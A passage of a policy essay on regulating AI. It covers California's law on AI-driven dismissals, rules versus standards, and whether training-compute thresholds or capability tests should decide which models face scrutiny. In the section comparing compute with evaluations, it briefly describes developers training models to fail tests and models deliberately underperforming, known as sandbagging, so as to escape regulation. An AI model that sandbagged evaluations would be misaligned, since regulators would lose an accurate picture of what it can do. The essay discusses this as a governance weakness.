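
Its scope follows Schuett's advice fairly closely. The definition covers AI, statistical modelling and data analytics if the output assists or replaces human discretion and materially affects people. A simple attendance score could qualify, but spam filters and calculators do not. The duty applies only to discipline and dismissal. In 2025, Newsom vetoed a wider version that would have covered almost all employment decisions, including hiring and promotion. He objected that it put duties on businesses that used "even the most innocuous tools" (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*).

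State Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, has pointed to workers dismissed by mistake and to errors and bias in AI systems, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026). If error were the whole reason, the principle would require a comparison with managers, who also make mistakes and have biases. Most jobs in California are "at will", so employers can usually end them without giving a reason. A manager can therefore dismiss someone on an uncorroborated hunch, but an employer that uses software has to check its output even if the software is unusually accurate. Either the law rests on the assumption that software makes worse decisions than managers, or it protects something other than accuracy.

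### Differences that average skill leaves out

The best defence of category rules is that crash rates and symptom scores leave out other differences between AI and people. For example, copies of the same model can all make the same mistake. Suppose 1,000 managers each assess one worker, and each independently has a 1% chance of wrongly dismissing that worker. About ten workers wrongly lose their jobs, and hardly ever more than 20. If the managers instead all follow the same software, which has a 1% chance of a flaw that causes every worker to be wrongly dismissed and otherwise makes no mistakes, the expected number is still ten, but there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 lose their jobs.

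An average error rate does not show how many decisions depend on the same system, so testing one copy is not enough. The danger comes from that number, and it would also arise if a national chain gave all its managers the same faulty manual. Shared software also has the advantage that a company can pause all its cars at once, while nobody can stop every human driver who has the same bad habit. In May 2026 Waymo paused freeway service in Phoenix and other cities because it needed to improve how its cars handled construction sites, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026). A regulator can respond to the danger by requiring gradual expansion, incident reports and a way to stop the whole fleet.

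Another worry is that no one may be answerable for the harm an AI does. Lemley and Casey (2019) point out that a robot's owner may have done nothing wrong, so a claim that depends on the owner's fault could fail. Judges, who are used to ordering people and companies to stop doing something, may also find it hard to give a robot such an order.

The law can fix much of this by naming someone who must pay or put things right. Illinois already makes a licensed professional fully responsible for the output of AI used as support, and could do the same for a supervised therapy chatbot. An employer that dismisses workers through software can still face a lawsuit. An injured person may also want someone to blame or punish, which insurance cannot provide. But the law usually offers at most compensation to people harmed by faulty machines or by drivers who did nothing wrong.

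It is harder to judge how an AI will perform outside the conditions it was tested in. A driving examiner who watches a learner for half an hour can assume much about how she will react to a fallen tree, because people have similar eyes and common sense. The examiner can infer less from watching software for the same time, because it may drive perfectly and then fail at something no person would find difficult. This is a good reason to ask for more evidence from an AI than from a human candidate with the same test score.

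Rare dangers in therapy create the same problem. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 200, a trial with 106 users would have about a 59% chance of including no such case. Larger trials and monitoring after release would help. In the meantime, a regulator can limit a system to tested conditions, such as dry city streets or patients with mild symptoms. The regulator can loosen this limit as results come in, so it is still based on performance.

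People may also have a claim to a human decision. This is the only one of these reasons that could hold however well a system performs. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation is a precedent. It gives people a right, with exceptions, not to face decisions based solely on automated processing when these have legal or similarly significant effects. Schuett cites guidance on that article, under which significant effects include those on someone's finances or access to health care, jobs or education.

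Part of the claim is about accuracy. A worker who was late because her father was dying can explain this to a manager, while attendance software may have no record of it, though better software could let her explain. The other part is about respect. She may want the person who takes away her job to hear her explanation, have the power to accept it and give her reasons in return, which a lower error rate does not provide. A clerk applying a strict formula by hand would fail her too, so the complaint is about decisions made without human judgement, whether or not AI makes them.

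The strength of the claim to a human depends on the task. Dismissal passes judgement on a person, and most people would want someone to listen. Hardly anyone thinks a pedestrian has a right to a human driver in an approaching car. Therapy is somewhere in between. In the Swedish trial, 49% of participants said they would prefer human feedback, 37% had no preference and 13% would choose AI. Those figures support a right to see a human therapist and to know which kind you are getting, but not a ban that also binds people who are happy with AI. For workers, a right that cannot be waived is easier to defend, because an employer could pressure them into giving up an optional one.

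Even where the claim is strong, a human signature may not satisfy it. The Swedish psychologist reviewed every AI message and changed none, perhaps because the messages were good or perhaps because the review was light. A manager who approves every dismissal the software recommends adds little for workers. California's requirement to corroborate the result is therefore more useful than only requiring a person to make the final decision, although much will depend on how courts interpret "primarily relies".

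### Which rules about categories survive

The principle allows a rule requiring AI systems to pass tests that human candidates can skip, because regulators know much more about what a human driver or therapist with a given qualification can do than about what new software can do. This reason weakens as evidence about a system builds up, so the rule should include a way for a system to qualify. Otherwise, it would treat a system with a long and excellent record the same as an untested one.

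The main fault of the Illinois ban on AI therapy is that it is permanent, whatever trials show. Its caution made sense in 2025, and a ban that expired on a fixed date or ended after good trial results would be justifiable. A permanent ban needs a reason that does not depend on results, and the state's other stated reason is to protect jobs. A legislature may decide to protect a profession from competition, but much of the harm falls on patients who cannot find a therapist. Dartmouth's researchers estimate that the US has one provider for every 1,600 people with depression or anxiety. A blanket ban on driverless taxis has the same fault, and the evidence against it is stronger.

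California's dismissal law is easier to defend, because it applies to a decision in which a human hearing has value of its own, and it leaves employers free to use the software. Another bill from the same package, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* (2026). This ban is harder to defend as a permanent rule, because patients mostly want an accurate diagnosis. If an AI proved more accurate than doctors at a particular diagnosis, letting a doctor overrule it could harm the patient.

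A person's claim to have a human decide cannot justify different limits on two AI systems, because neither is human. Only facts about the task and how people deploy the systems can justify different limits. These include how many copies are running, who is responsible for them and how they perform in untested conditions. Training compute and architecture matter only as evidence of such facts.

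## Why use compute as a stand-in for capability at all?

A good test of a model is better evidence of what it can do than the number of operations used to train it. But lawmakers often settle for weaker evidence because better evidence costs more or comes too late. For example, a minimum driving age of 16 excludes some responsible 15-year-olds and allows some reckless adults to drive. Lawmakers know this and use age anyway because it is easy to check.

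### Rules, standards and their mistakes

Lawyers call a speed limit of 55 miles per hour a rule, because it settles in advance what the law forbids. A duty to drive safely is a standard, which someone has to interpret in each case. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares their costs. Rules typically cost more to create, because lawmakers have to decide beforehand where to draw the line. Standards tend to cost more to use, because people have to work out what a standard requires before they act, and a court has to work it out again afterwards. People are also more likely to comply when they can find out cheaply how a rule applies to them.

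The EU's AI Act contains both a standard and a rule. "High-impact capabilities" is a standard, because a developer has to judge whether its model matches the most advanced ones. The 10^25 FLOP threshold is a rule that replaces this judgement with a number. The drafters had to choose the number once, and the European Commission has to revise it occasionally, but every developer that plans a large model avoids having to interpret the standard.

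A capability threshold can also be a rule, though a more complicated one, if a regulator publishes the test and the pass mark in advance. Kaplow (1995), in *A Model of the Optimal Complexity of Legal Rules*, finds that complicated rules control behaviour better because they distinguish between acts with different consequences. They are also harder to understand and apply, and some people won't bother to learn them. The choice between compute and capability therefore depends largely on how much the extra accuracy is worth.

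Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, explains why anyone would follow a rule in a case where it gives the wrong answer. His example is a restaurant's "No dogs allowed" sign. The rule is over-inclusive because it keeps out a well-behaved guide dog, and under-inclusive because it allows bears. The staff could judge each animal for themselves instead, but they would make mistakes too. The crude rule's mistakes may look more foolish, but if it leads to six in 1,000 cases and individual judgement leads to ten, the rule is better.

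Schauer doesn't claim that the comparison always favours rules. For AI, his argument is strongest against letting officials judge each model by general impression, or letting developers judge their own. It is weaker against a well-designed test, which may produce fewer errors than a compute threshold.

He also thinks correcting an over-inclusive rule seems to take less authority than correcting an under-inclusive one. Under a "no dogs" rule, a waiter who lets in a guide dog is making an exception, whereas one who throws out a bear is extending the rule to an animal it doesn't cover. The AI Act likewise has separate procedures, rebuttal for over-inclusion and designation for under-inclusion.

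A compute threshold also limits officials' power. They can dispute a developer's arithmetic but can't change the threshold for one company, much as a police officer enforcing a speed limit decides how fast a car was going but not how fast is too fast. A capability test gives more power to whoever designs and marks it, such as the NSA under the US order of June 2026.

### How compute compares with capability tests

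Heim and Koessler judge training compute and capability evaluations by the same six criteria. They rate evaluations higher only on how closely the measure tracks risk. More compute generally goes with more ability, but an evaluation measures ability directly. It still doesn't show how much harm the model will do, and Heim and Koessler warn that a set of test results can make it seem that every danger has been covered when it hasn't.

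Compute is much easier to measure than capability, and it can be expressed as a single number. The results of capability evaluations can change when testers slightly reword a question, and researchers have produced competing benchmarks for the same ability. Showing that a model can't do something is particularly hard, because a failed attempt may only mean that the testers didn't find the right approach. Heim and Koessler made these points in July 2024, about a year after what they describe as the first paper on evaluating dangerous capabilities. Governments have since set up their own testing programmes, so this part of the comparison may be more out of date than the rest, although testing is still error-prone.

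Compute has the advantage of being known earlier, even if tests improve. A leading model can need tens of thousands of chips and many millions of dollars, so a company plans the training run in detail and knows roughly how much compute it will use before it starts. Nobody can test a model's capabilities before it exists, and experts who try to forecast them disagree widely.

Compute is also harder to manipulate than test scores, according to Heim and Koessler. If a developer cuts compute to stay below a threshold but keeps the same architecture and training method, it gets a weaker model, so avoiding the rule also reduces the risk. A developer can lower a test score without making the model less capable, for instance by training it to fail the kinds of question in the test or by choosing evaluations on which it does badly. A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call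 sandbagging. Companies usually want high scores, but they have a reason to want low ones if high scores would delay a product.

This argument holds only while the training method stays the same. Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute, which Heim and Koessler regard as natural progress, not circumvention. That may be fair, but a capable model that falls below the compute threshold escapes scrutiny whatever the developer's motive.

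Outsiders can check compute without learning many secrets. A company that rents out chips can confirm how much computation a customer used without seeing the model's design or training data. To verify a capability claim, inspectors may need access to the model and the skill to test it themselves. In 2024, Heim and Koessler doubted that regulators had this skill. They also worried that published results could reveal how efficient a developer's methods were and intensify competition.

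The cloud company's help is less useful when a developer owns its chips, because no outside supplier has a record of how it used them. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an opinion piece from late 2024, still considers secret training of a frontier model very unlikely, because a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars and then lie to the government, with a good chance of being caught. This is a reason to expect large companies to report honestly, but it doesn't apply to a government that wants to hide its own training run.

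The last criterion is cost. Heim and Koessler estimate that a final training run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in 2024, and one of 10^26 about $70 million. These estimates are low, because they assume a low rental price for chips and leave out salaries and all other computing, but they are still more than most startups and university groups can spend, which keeps those groups below the thresholds. Capability also tends to rise with a developer's spending, so the two measures differ less on this criterion than on the others.

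A fixed compute threshold protects small developers less as chips improve. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys from machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. If that continued, the $70 million run would cost about $35 million in the second half of 2026 and $17.5 million two years later. The threshold would gradually cover smaller companies, even if the models just above it became no more dangerous.

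### Why not another proxy?

Regulators could count parameters or users instead of compute. Parameters are easy to count, but developers can remove some after training with little loss of ability, and a mixture-of-experts design can add many without making the model more capable. The number of users shows how far a model's failures could spread, but nobody knows it until after release.

"Effective compute" would adjust for better algorithms. If a new method reached the same performance with a quarter of the operations, a run of 10^25 FLOP with that method would count as 4 × 10^25 FLOP. But "the same performance" is hard to define. A definition based on the model's prediction error may be only weakly related to dangerous skills, and one based on capability tests has all the problems of those tests. Heim and Koessler therefore recommended in 2024 that companies use effective compute internally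 and that regulators not use it yet.

### What compute should decide

In September 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill that defined the models it covered by compute and cost. Transformer reports that he questioned whether a rule should use these figures or evaluate a system's actual risks regardless of them. A regulator can do both, using compute to decide which models to evaluate and the evaluations to decide what to restrict.

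Heim and Koessler base their proposal for a compute filter on the principle that cruder measures should have less burdensome and less final consequences. They think most AI rules shouldn't depend on compute at all, because a model of any size can infringe copyright or expose private information.

Heim and a co-author would let compute alone determine what a company must do if the threshold is so high that it affects only a few rich companies, because even an unnecessary check would be a small cost to them. Heim had earlier proposed, with a different co-author, that the largest providers of computing power should have to check who their customers are.

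*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* also recommends using compute as a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny, but Heim co-wrote it, so it isn't independent support. The EU's use of a similar approach for websites is better evidence that it is workable. Under the Digital Services Act, an online platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU has to assess its systemic risks. The user count shows only that regulators should find out whether the platform is harmful.

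A regulator could exempt narrow systems, such as chess programs, and begin with a short, cheap test for the rest. Transformer therefore overstates the burden when it argues that without a filter, every new model would need an expensive evaluation and many startups would not survive. But the short test would itself be a filter, and it would have two of the weaknesses that Heim and Koessler identify: developers could not know the result before training, and they could prepare their models to do badly on it.

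### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose developers release 200 models in a year and ten of them are dangerous. A compute threshold flags 30 models, including eight of the dangerous ones. A full capability test costs $1 million per model. It detects 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. The table gives average results, so some are not whole numbers.

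| Rule | Dangerous models restricted (of 10) | Harmless models restricted (of 190) | Cost of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict every model above the compute threshold | 8 | 22 | None |
| Test all 200 models | 9 | 9.5 | $200 million |
| Test only the 30 models above the threshold | 7.2 | 1.1 | $30 million |

If the regulator restricts models based on compute alone, it spends nothing on tests but restricts almost three harmless models for every dangerous one. Testing every model catches the largest number of dangerous models, but harmless models outnumber dangerous ones by 19 to one, so even a 5% error rate produces slightly more false alarms than correct ones.

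The two-stage rule restricts far fewer harmless models because a harmless model must both exceed the compute threshold and get a wrong test result to be restricted. About 87% of the models it restricts are dangerous, compared with 49% when the regulator tests everything and 27% when it uses compute alone. But the rule misses more dangerous models than either stage would alone, because a model that passes either one goes unrestricted. The compute filter catches 80% of dangerous models and the test detects 90% of those, so the rule catches 72% overall.

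Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm a dangerous model would do. Testing the other 170 models would cost developers or the regulator another $170 million. On average, they would catch 1.8 more dangerous models, at about $94 million each, and wrongly restrict 8.4 more harmless ones. The extra testing would be well worth the money if a dangerous model typically caused $10 billion of damage, but not if it caused $20 million.

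Now suppose that developers find ways to build dangerous models with less compute. The threshold still flags 30 models, but these include only five of the ten dangerous ones. The two-stage rule still costs $30 million, and on average it now catches 4.5 dangerous models and wrongly restricts 1.25 harmless ones. Even a perfect test would catch only five dangerous models, because the rule doesn't test models below the threshold.

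The regulator might not notice the change. It would have tested 30 models and found four or five dangerous ones, which could equally mean that developers had built fewer dangerous models that year. To find out, it would have to test some models below the threshold. Testing a random sample of 17 of those 170 models would cost $17 million, and the sample would have only about a 41% chance of including any of the five dangerous models that the filter missed. The case for the two-stage rule therefore depends heavily on how many dangerous models exceed the compute threshold.

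## How closely does capability follow training compute?

Across all language models, capability follows training compute fairly loosely. Compute explains much more of the improvement in the best models, but the same amount of compute produces more capability every year.

### Smooth scaling laws, uneven tasks

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues showed that a language model's loss, the error in its predictions, falls smoothly as training compute rises. Under their scaling law, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by the same proportion. If going from 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP cuts the error by 10%, so does going from 10^25 to 10^26. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues separated the effect of a larger model from that of more training data. Developers use such laws to predict the result of an expensive training run from small, cheap ones.

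Regulators care about what a model can do, but loss averages a model's prediction error over all kinds of text. A model can get better at predicting recipes and football reports without getting better at chemistry. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On other tasks, performance got worse as loss fell, rose and then fell, or showed no clear trend. On some, models made little progress up to a certain point and then improved sharply. This last pattern should worry regulators most, because they could not foresee the improvement by testing smaller models.

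Some of the irregularity comes from how researchers test models. Lourie and colleagues compared two studies that shared ten tasks and found different trends on three of them. On a test of everyday reasoning, accuracy went up and down in the first study but followed a clean trend in the second, which gave the models more answers to choose from. The models in the second study had at most a billion parameters, so the findings may not carry over to models hundreds of times larger.

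*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts language models' accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for standard scaling curves. But the network needs a language model's earlier test results and detailed data on that model's prediction errors, so a regulator who knows only the total training FLOP can't make such a forecast.

### Compute and benchmark scores

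Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured how much compute explains across 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and fitted this equation:

log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log10(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

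The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, after a correction for guessing. All else equal, ten times as much compute raises a model's score from 50% to about 69%, or from 90% to about 95%.

Differences in compute explained 32% of the variation in scores. Another 47% was specific to individual models, and release dates and developers explained roughly the remaining fifth. Among ten major developers, whose models vary less in quality, compute explained 45% of the variation.

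Individual models differ enough in efficiency to matter for the legal thresholds. Mertens and colleagues found that, even after allowing for developer and release period, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as models at the 10th percentile. If the same spread holds for very large models, an efficient model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP could match an inefficient one trained with about 2 × 10^26, but only the inefficient model would cross the EU and US state thresholds.

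Compute looks much more important in explaining how the best models improved. The top score rose from 30.2% in the first period (Llama 2 70B) to 84.6% in the last (GPT-4.5), a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. The extra compute alone would account for a gain of 2.9, but GPT-4.5 was relatively inefficient for an OpenAI model, which offset some of it. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of the earlier model's performance and 88% of the later one's to compute. These shares describe how two models reached their scores, not how accurately a regulator could rank the leading models by FLOP. The 32% and 45% are more relevant to ranking models.

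The frontier result also depends on an outside estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute, about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. A reader commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post about efficiency, estimated about 2 × 10^26, a twentieth as much. Using the lower figure in the same equation, compute would account for a rise of about 1.9, or roughly three-quarters of the improvement. When the researchers excluded every model whose compute figure came from the source of the higher estimate, compute was still the main driver of progress at the frontier.

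MMLU-Pro is only one test. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines many. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains the method and applies it to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The method estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so a high score on a hard test counts for more than a high score on an easy one. When the researchers plotted ability against the logarithm of compute, they found a roughly straight line. This can't be a result of how they built the scale, because the method uses no data on compute.

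Epoch AI says general capability correlates strongly with both training compute and release date. Newer models tend to be trained with more compute and better methods, so the correlation with compute overstates the effect of compute alone.

General ability is also an imperfect guide to any one task. The index's correlation with single benchmarks has a median of 0.90 but falls as low as 0.46, where it explains only about a fifth of the variation in scores. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models scored higher on a programming test than their general ability predicted, and lower on a test that uses images. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis with a test of hard mathematics, the gap in efficiency between individual models grew from 41 times to 186 times. Compute may therefore be even less useful for setting a limit on one skill, such as breaking into networks,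 than the results for general tests suggest.

### Missing compute figures

All these estimates leave out some of the most important models. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that above 10^24 FLOP, accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, rose about 12 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute. But the data exclude many of the best performers, including OpenAI's o1, because Epoch had no estimate of their compute. Mertens and colleagues leave out models trained to reason at length before answering because they had no data on how much compute those models used for reasoning. When they added ten such models, progress at the frontier depended less on scale, although scale was still the largest factor.

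The leading developers no longer publish how much compute they use. Even for 2023, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) has compute figures for only 44 of 70 notable new models. Epoch AI searched for models that might have taken more than 10^25 FLOP to train by looking for ones that scored as well as models known to be above that level. This is sensible, but it assumes that capability follows compute, so it will tend to miss models that are unusually good for their size. Regulators have to rely on what developers tell them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found no independent technical system for checking reported compute in the EU, the US or the UK.

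Despite these gaps, Epoch has concluded that OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65 at its high reasoning setting. That difference is about what the leading models normally gain in a year. Much of the improvement came from reasoning training, which adds far more ability per operation than further pre-training would. A regulator who ranked the two models by training compute would probably have placed GPT-4.5 above the more capable GPT-5.

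### How fast efficiency improves

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability developers get from a given amount of training compute. It rises when they find better training methods, architectures or data. Researchers usually express progress as the factor by which required compute falls each year for a fixed level of capability, and their estimates vary widely.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls, at about 3x a year. The estimate covers only pre-training and uses models from 2012 to 2023. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that, after an update to the data, its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5x to 64x.

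Ho and colleagues later arrived at about 6x with the combined benchmark scale. They assume that

ability = k × ln(compute) + b

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. They estimated k at 0.168 by comparing Llama models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The same ability therefore needed e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times, less compute each year. The result is very sensitive to k. Depending on which generation of Llama they used, the central estimate was 4x, 5x or 20x, and the full range was 1x to 50x.

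Much higher figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. The analysis estimates how quickly the compute other developers need to reproduce a capability falls once someone has achieved it. Catching up can be faster than advancing the frontier, because followers know that the goal is possible and can train on the leading model's outputs. For each level on an index of benchmark scores, the analysis tracks the least compute any model has used to reach it. That minimum fell by a median of 16x a year and a weighted average of about 60x.

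The rates for separate capability levels ranged from about 2x to 30,000x, which suggests that the method is fragile. In the discussion of the full post, a critic argued that the average was high because of Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, two models that used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When the post's author removed both, the average fell from 60x to 44x and the median stayed at 16x, and the critic withdrew the point. Other objections are harder to answer. Newer models can look more efficient than they are because developers may tune them to popular tests and test questions may leak into the training data. Even so, the critic agreed that 3x was too low for catching up. After considering other evidence, the author's best guess was 20x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

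Data from Mertens and colleagues show a similar difference between general progress and catching up. They find that methods common to the whole field became 7.5 times more efficient between their first and last periods, or between 3x and 4x a year. But the least compute a major developer used to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold, and with small developers included it fell about 8,000-fold. Spread over the 26 months from January 2023 to March 2025, those declines are about 6x and 60x a year. A score of 15% is low, however, and the compute needed for a difficult capability may not fall so quickly.

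Epoch AI's review, whose author helped produce some of the estimates, gives a guess of about 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. Relying on any one of these figures would be a mistake. For a threshold, the catch-up rate matters more than progress at the frontier, because it determines how soon smaller models can do what only the largest could do before. The evidence suggests the catch-up rate is more than 3x a year.

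### How a fixed threshold ages

Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. The table shows how much compute a later model would need for the same capability.

| Efficiency gain per year | After one year | After three years | Time until a tenth of the compute is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| 6x | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 15 months |
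| 16x | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^22 | 10 months |
| 60x | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^20 | 7 months |

Even at the slowest of these rates, the compute needed to reach the capability falls below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP within three years. At the 6x rate, it is less than a twentieth of that threshold by then.

These calculations assume that the rate is constant and the same for every task, developer and scale. In the bottom row, this assumption implies that a model that recently needed 10^26 operations will soon need only 4.6 × 10^20. That is hard to believe, because a single A100 chip at full speed could perform that many in about two and a half weeks. Rates that high probably describe short periods of catching up from an inefficient starting point.

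Efficiency gains may also be larger for large models. Epoch AI discusses experiments comparing a modern transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with an LSTM, an older type of network. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If other improvements work the same way, small models will benefit less than the table implies, and a fixed threshold will take longer to become outdated. But these experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, far below any legal threshold. Better training data probably also explains much of the progress, and it may help small models just as much. Ho and colleagues say they didn't have enough data to test whether the rate of progress depends on scale.

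While a given capability takes less compute to reach over time, the largest training runs keep growing. In Epoch AI's central forecast, the compute used in the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, a threshold set at the compute of the largest run would equal about 1% of the largest run's compute three years later. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch's data to exceed 10^26 FLOP. Epoch expected about 30 notable models to have exceeded that level by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030.

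These forecasts depend heavily on investment. Epoch AI expects about 10 models by 2027 and 61 by 2030 if spending levels off because progress disappoints, and 80 and 528 if spending booms. The counts exclude unannounced models and treat all versions built on one training run as a single model. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

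In August 2026, an article from the Center for Data Innovation, a US think tank, *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, argued that a fixed line at 10^26 FLOP will come to cover some models it shouldn't and miss others it should cover. Whether it covers too many depends on the purpose of the law. If the aim is to cover the few most advanced models, as in the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities, a line that 200 models have crossed covers far too many. But a growing number above the line may be correct for a law aimed at models with a particular dangerous ability, since a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2029 will probably be more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2025.

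For a law about a particular dangerous ability, the larger problem is models below the compute threshold, because developing a model with that ability takes less and less compute. Raising the threshold would keep the law focused on the most advanced models but would exempt more models that have the ability.

### Do new capabilities still appear first in the largest models?

The computer scientist Sara Hooker made an early case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She called them shortsighted in their current form and expected that they would not reduce risk. In her view, the relationship between compute and risk is very uncertain and changes quickly, and lawmakers who rely on a threshold overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will emerge at which scale.

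Later evidence supports much of this. Lourie and colleagues found that performance followed a predictable trend on only 39% of the tasks they examined. Nobody knows the rate of efficiency gains to within a factor of ten.

In a joint article, writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind's policy newsletter accept that compute is becoming a worse proxy for capability. When the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute, and more of it reliably produced better models. Developers now rely more on other methods, and the usual ways of counting compute miss some of these. But the writers still expect the most advanced capabilities to appear "at the top of compute spend". Like Heim and Koessler, they would use compute as a first filter.

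This reply is more plausible if it claims only that new capabilities first appear somewhere among the largest training runs, since GPT-5 shows that the largest run does not always produce the best model. The weaker claim would be enough to justify using a compute threshold as a filter, because the threshold only has to catch those models, not rank them. The analysis by Mertens and colleagues supports this claim for models up to March 2025, though it mostly leaves out reasoning models.

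Even then, the filter would work only for a limited time. If a new ability first appeared in a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, a threshold of 10^26 would catch that model and probably its closest rivals. At the rates in the table, models below the threshold could have the same ability 7 to 25 months later.

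## Which models does a compute threshold misjudge, and why?

A compute total counts every operation equally, but some kinds of training add much more ability per operation than others. A model can also gain ability from a stronger model's outputs or from tools that people connect to it after release. A threshold therefore misses some capable models. It also covers some weak models whose developers used a lot of compute inefficiently.

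### Reasoning training

After pre-training, developers can use reinforcement learning to teach a language model to reason. The model writes many attempts at a problem, often in mathematics or programming, where software can check the answer. Training then makes the model more likely to reason as it did in the successful attempts. Models trained this way tend to write much longer chains of reasoning before they answer.

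The best-known example involves two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and o1. According to a joint article by writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond and 50% on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, while o1 scored 77% and 95%. The writers think that o1's reasoning training probably took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, and that using that much compute for more pre-training would hardly have changed the scores.

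Epoch AI estimates GPT-4o's training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If o1 took 10% more, its total would be about 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Both models would then be above the EU threshold and below the one in US state laws, so neither threshold would distinguish between them.

These figures are partly guesswork, because OpenAI has not published the compute for either model or confirmed that it built o1 on GPT-4o. The scores also combine the effects of o1's extra training and its extra time to reason during the tests. The starting point of R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is more certain. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, which took a fifth as much compute as pre-training the base model.

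Leading developers don't publish how much of their training compute now goes into reasoning, but *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) gives a full breakdown for one family of language models. Reinforcement learning took about 1.4 million GPU-hours, or 17% of the total, not counting the compute used to generate data beforehand.

Reinforcement learning probably accounted for a smaller share of operations than of GPU-hours, because chips are often idle during it. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on another model family, estimates that chips ran at 85% of their capacity during continued pre-training, but at only 35% and 56% in two stages of reinforcement learning. If chips in the first project ran at similar rates, the 17% of GPU-hours it spent on reinforcement learning would be about 8% to 12% of its operations.

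Some developers use far more compute after pre-training. Cursor, which makes programming software, reported in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that it had used more compute after pre-training than its base model's pre-training had taken. Cursor built Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor claims that 85% of the finished model's compute went into its own additional training and reinforcement learning. That figure includes ordinary training on code, so the share used to train reasoning is lower.

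Experiments with small models suggest that the best share of compute to spend on reinforcement learning grows with model size. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that, for a fixed compute budget, the best share was about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters and 28% for one with 680 million. Commercial models are many times larger, so the trend may not hold for them.

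A compute threshold is more likely to catch models improved by reasoning training as developers use more compute for that training. The reasoning training behind o1's large improvement added less than a tenth to the compute count, whereas Composer 1.5's more than doubled it. Suppose a base model took 3 × 10^24 FLOP and, as with Composer 2.5, this was 15% of the finished model's total. The total would be 2 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU threshold. The company that did the extra training would also have used almost six times the base model's compute, far more than the one third at which the European Commission treats such a company as a provider.

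### Distillation

In distillation, a small "student" model is trained to imitate a larger "teacher". The student can learn from the teacher's text or from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. The probabilities carry more information because they also show which wrong answers were nearly right. Epoch AI and its co-authors report that DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and only 3% of the training compute.

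A regulator can count the compute for the student's own training, for the teacher's outputs and for the teacher's original training. Suppose these took 6 × 10^24, 5 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP respectively:

- The student's training alone is below the EU threshold.
- Adding the generation of the teacher's outputs brings the count to 1.1 × 10^25, just above the EU threshold.
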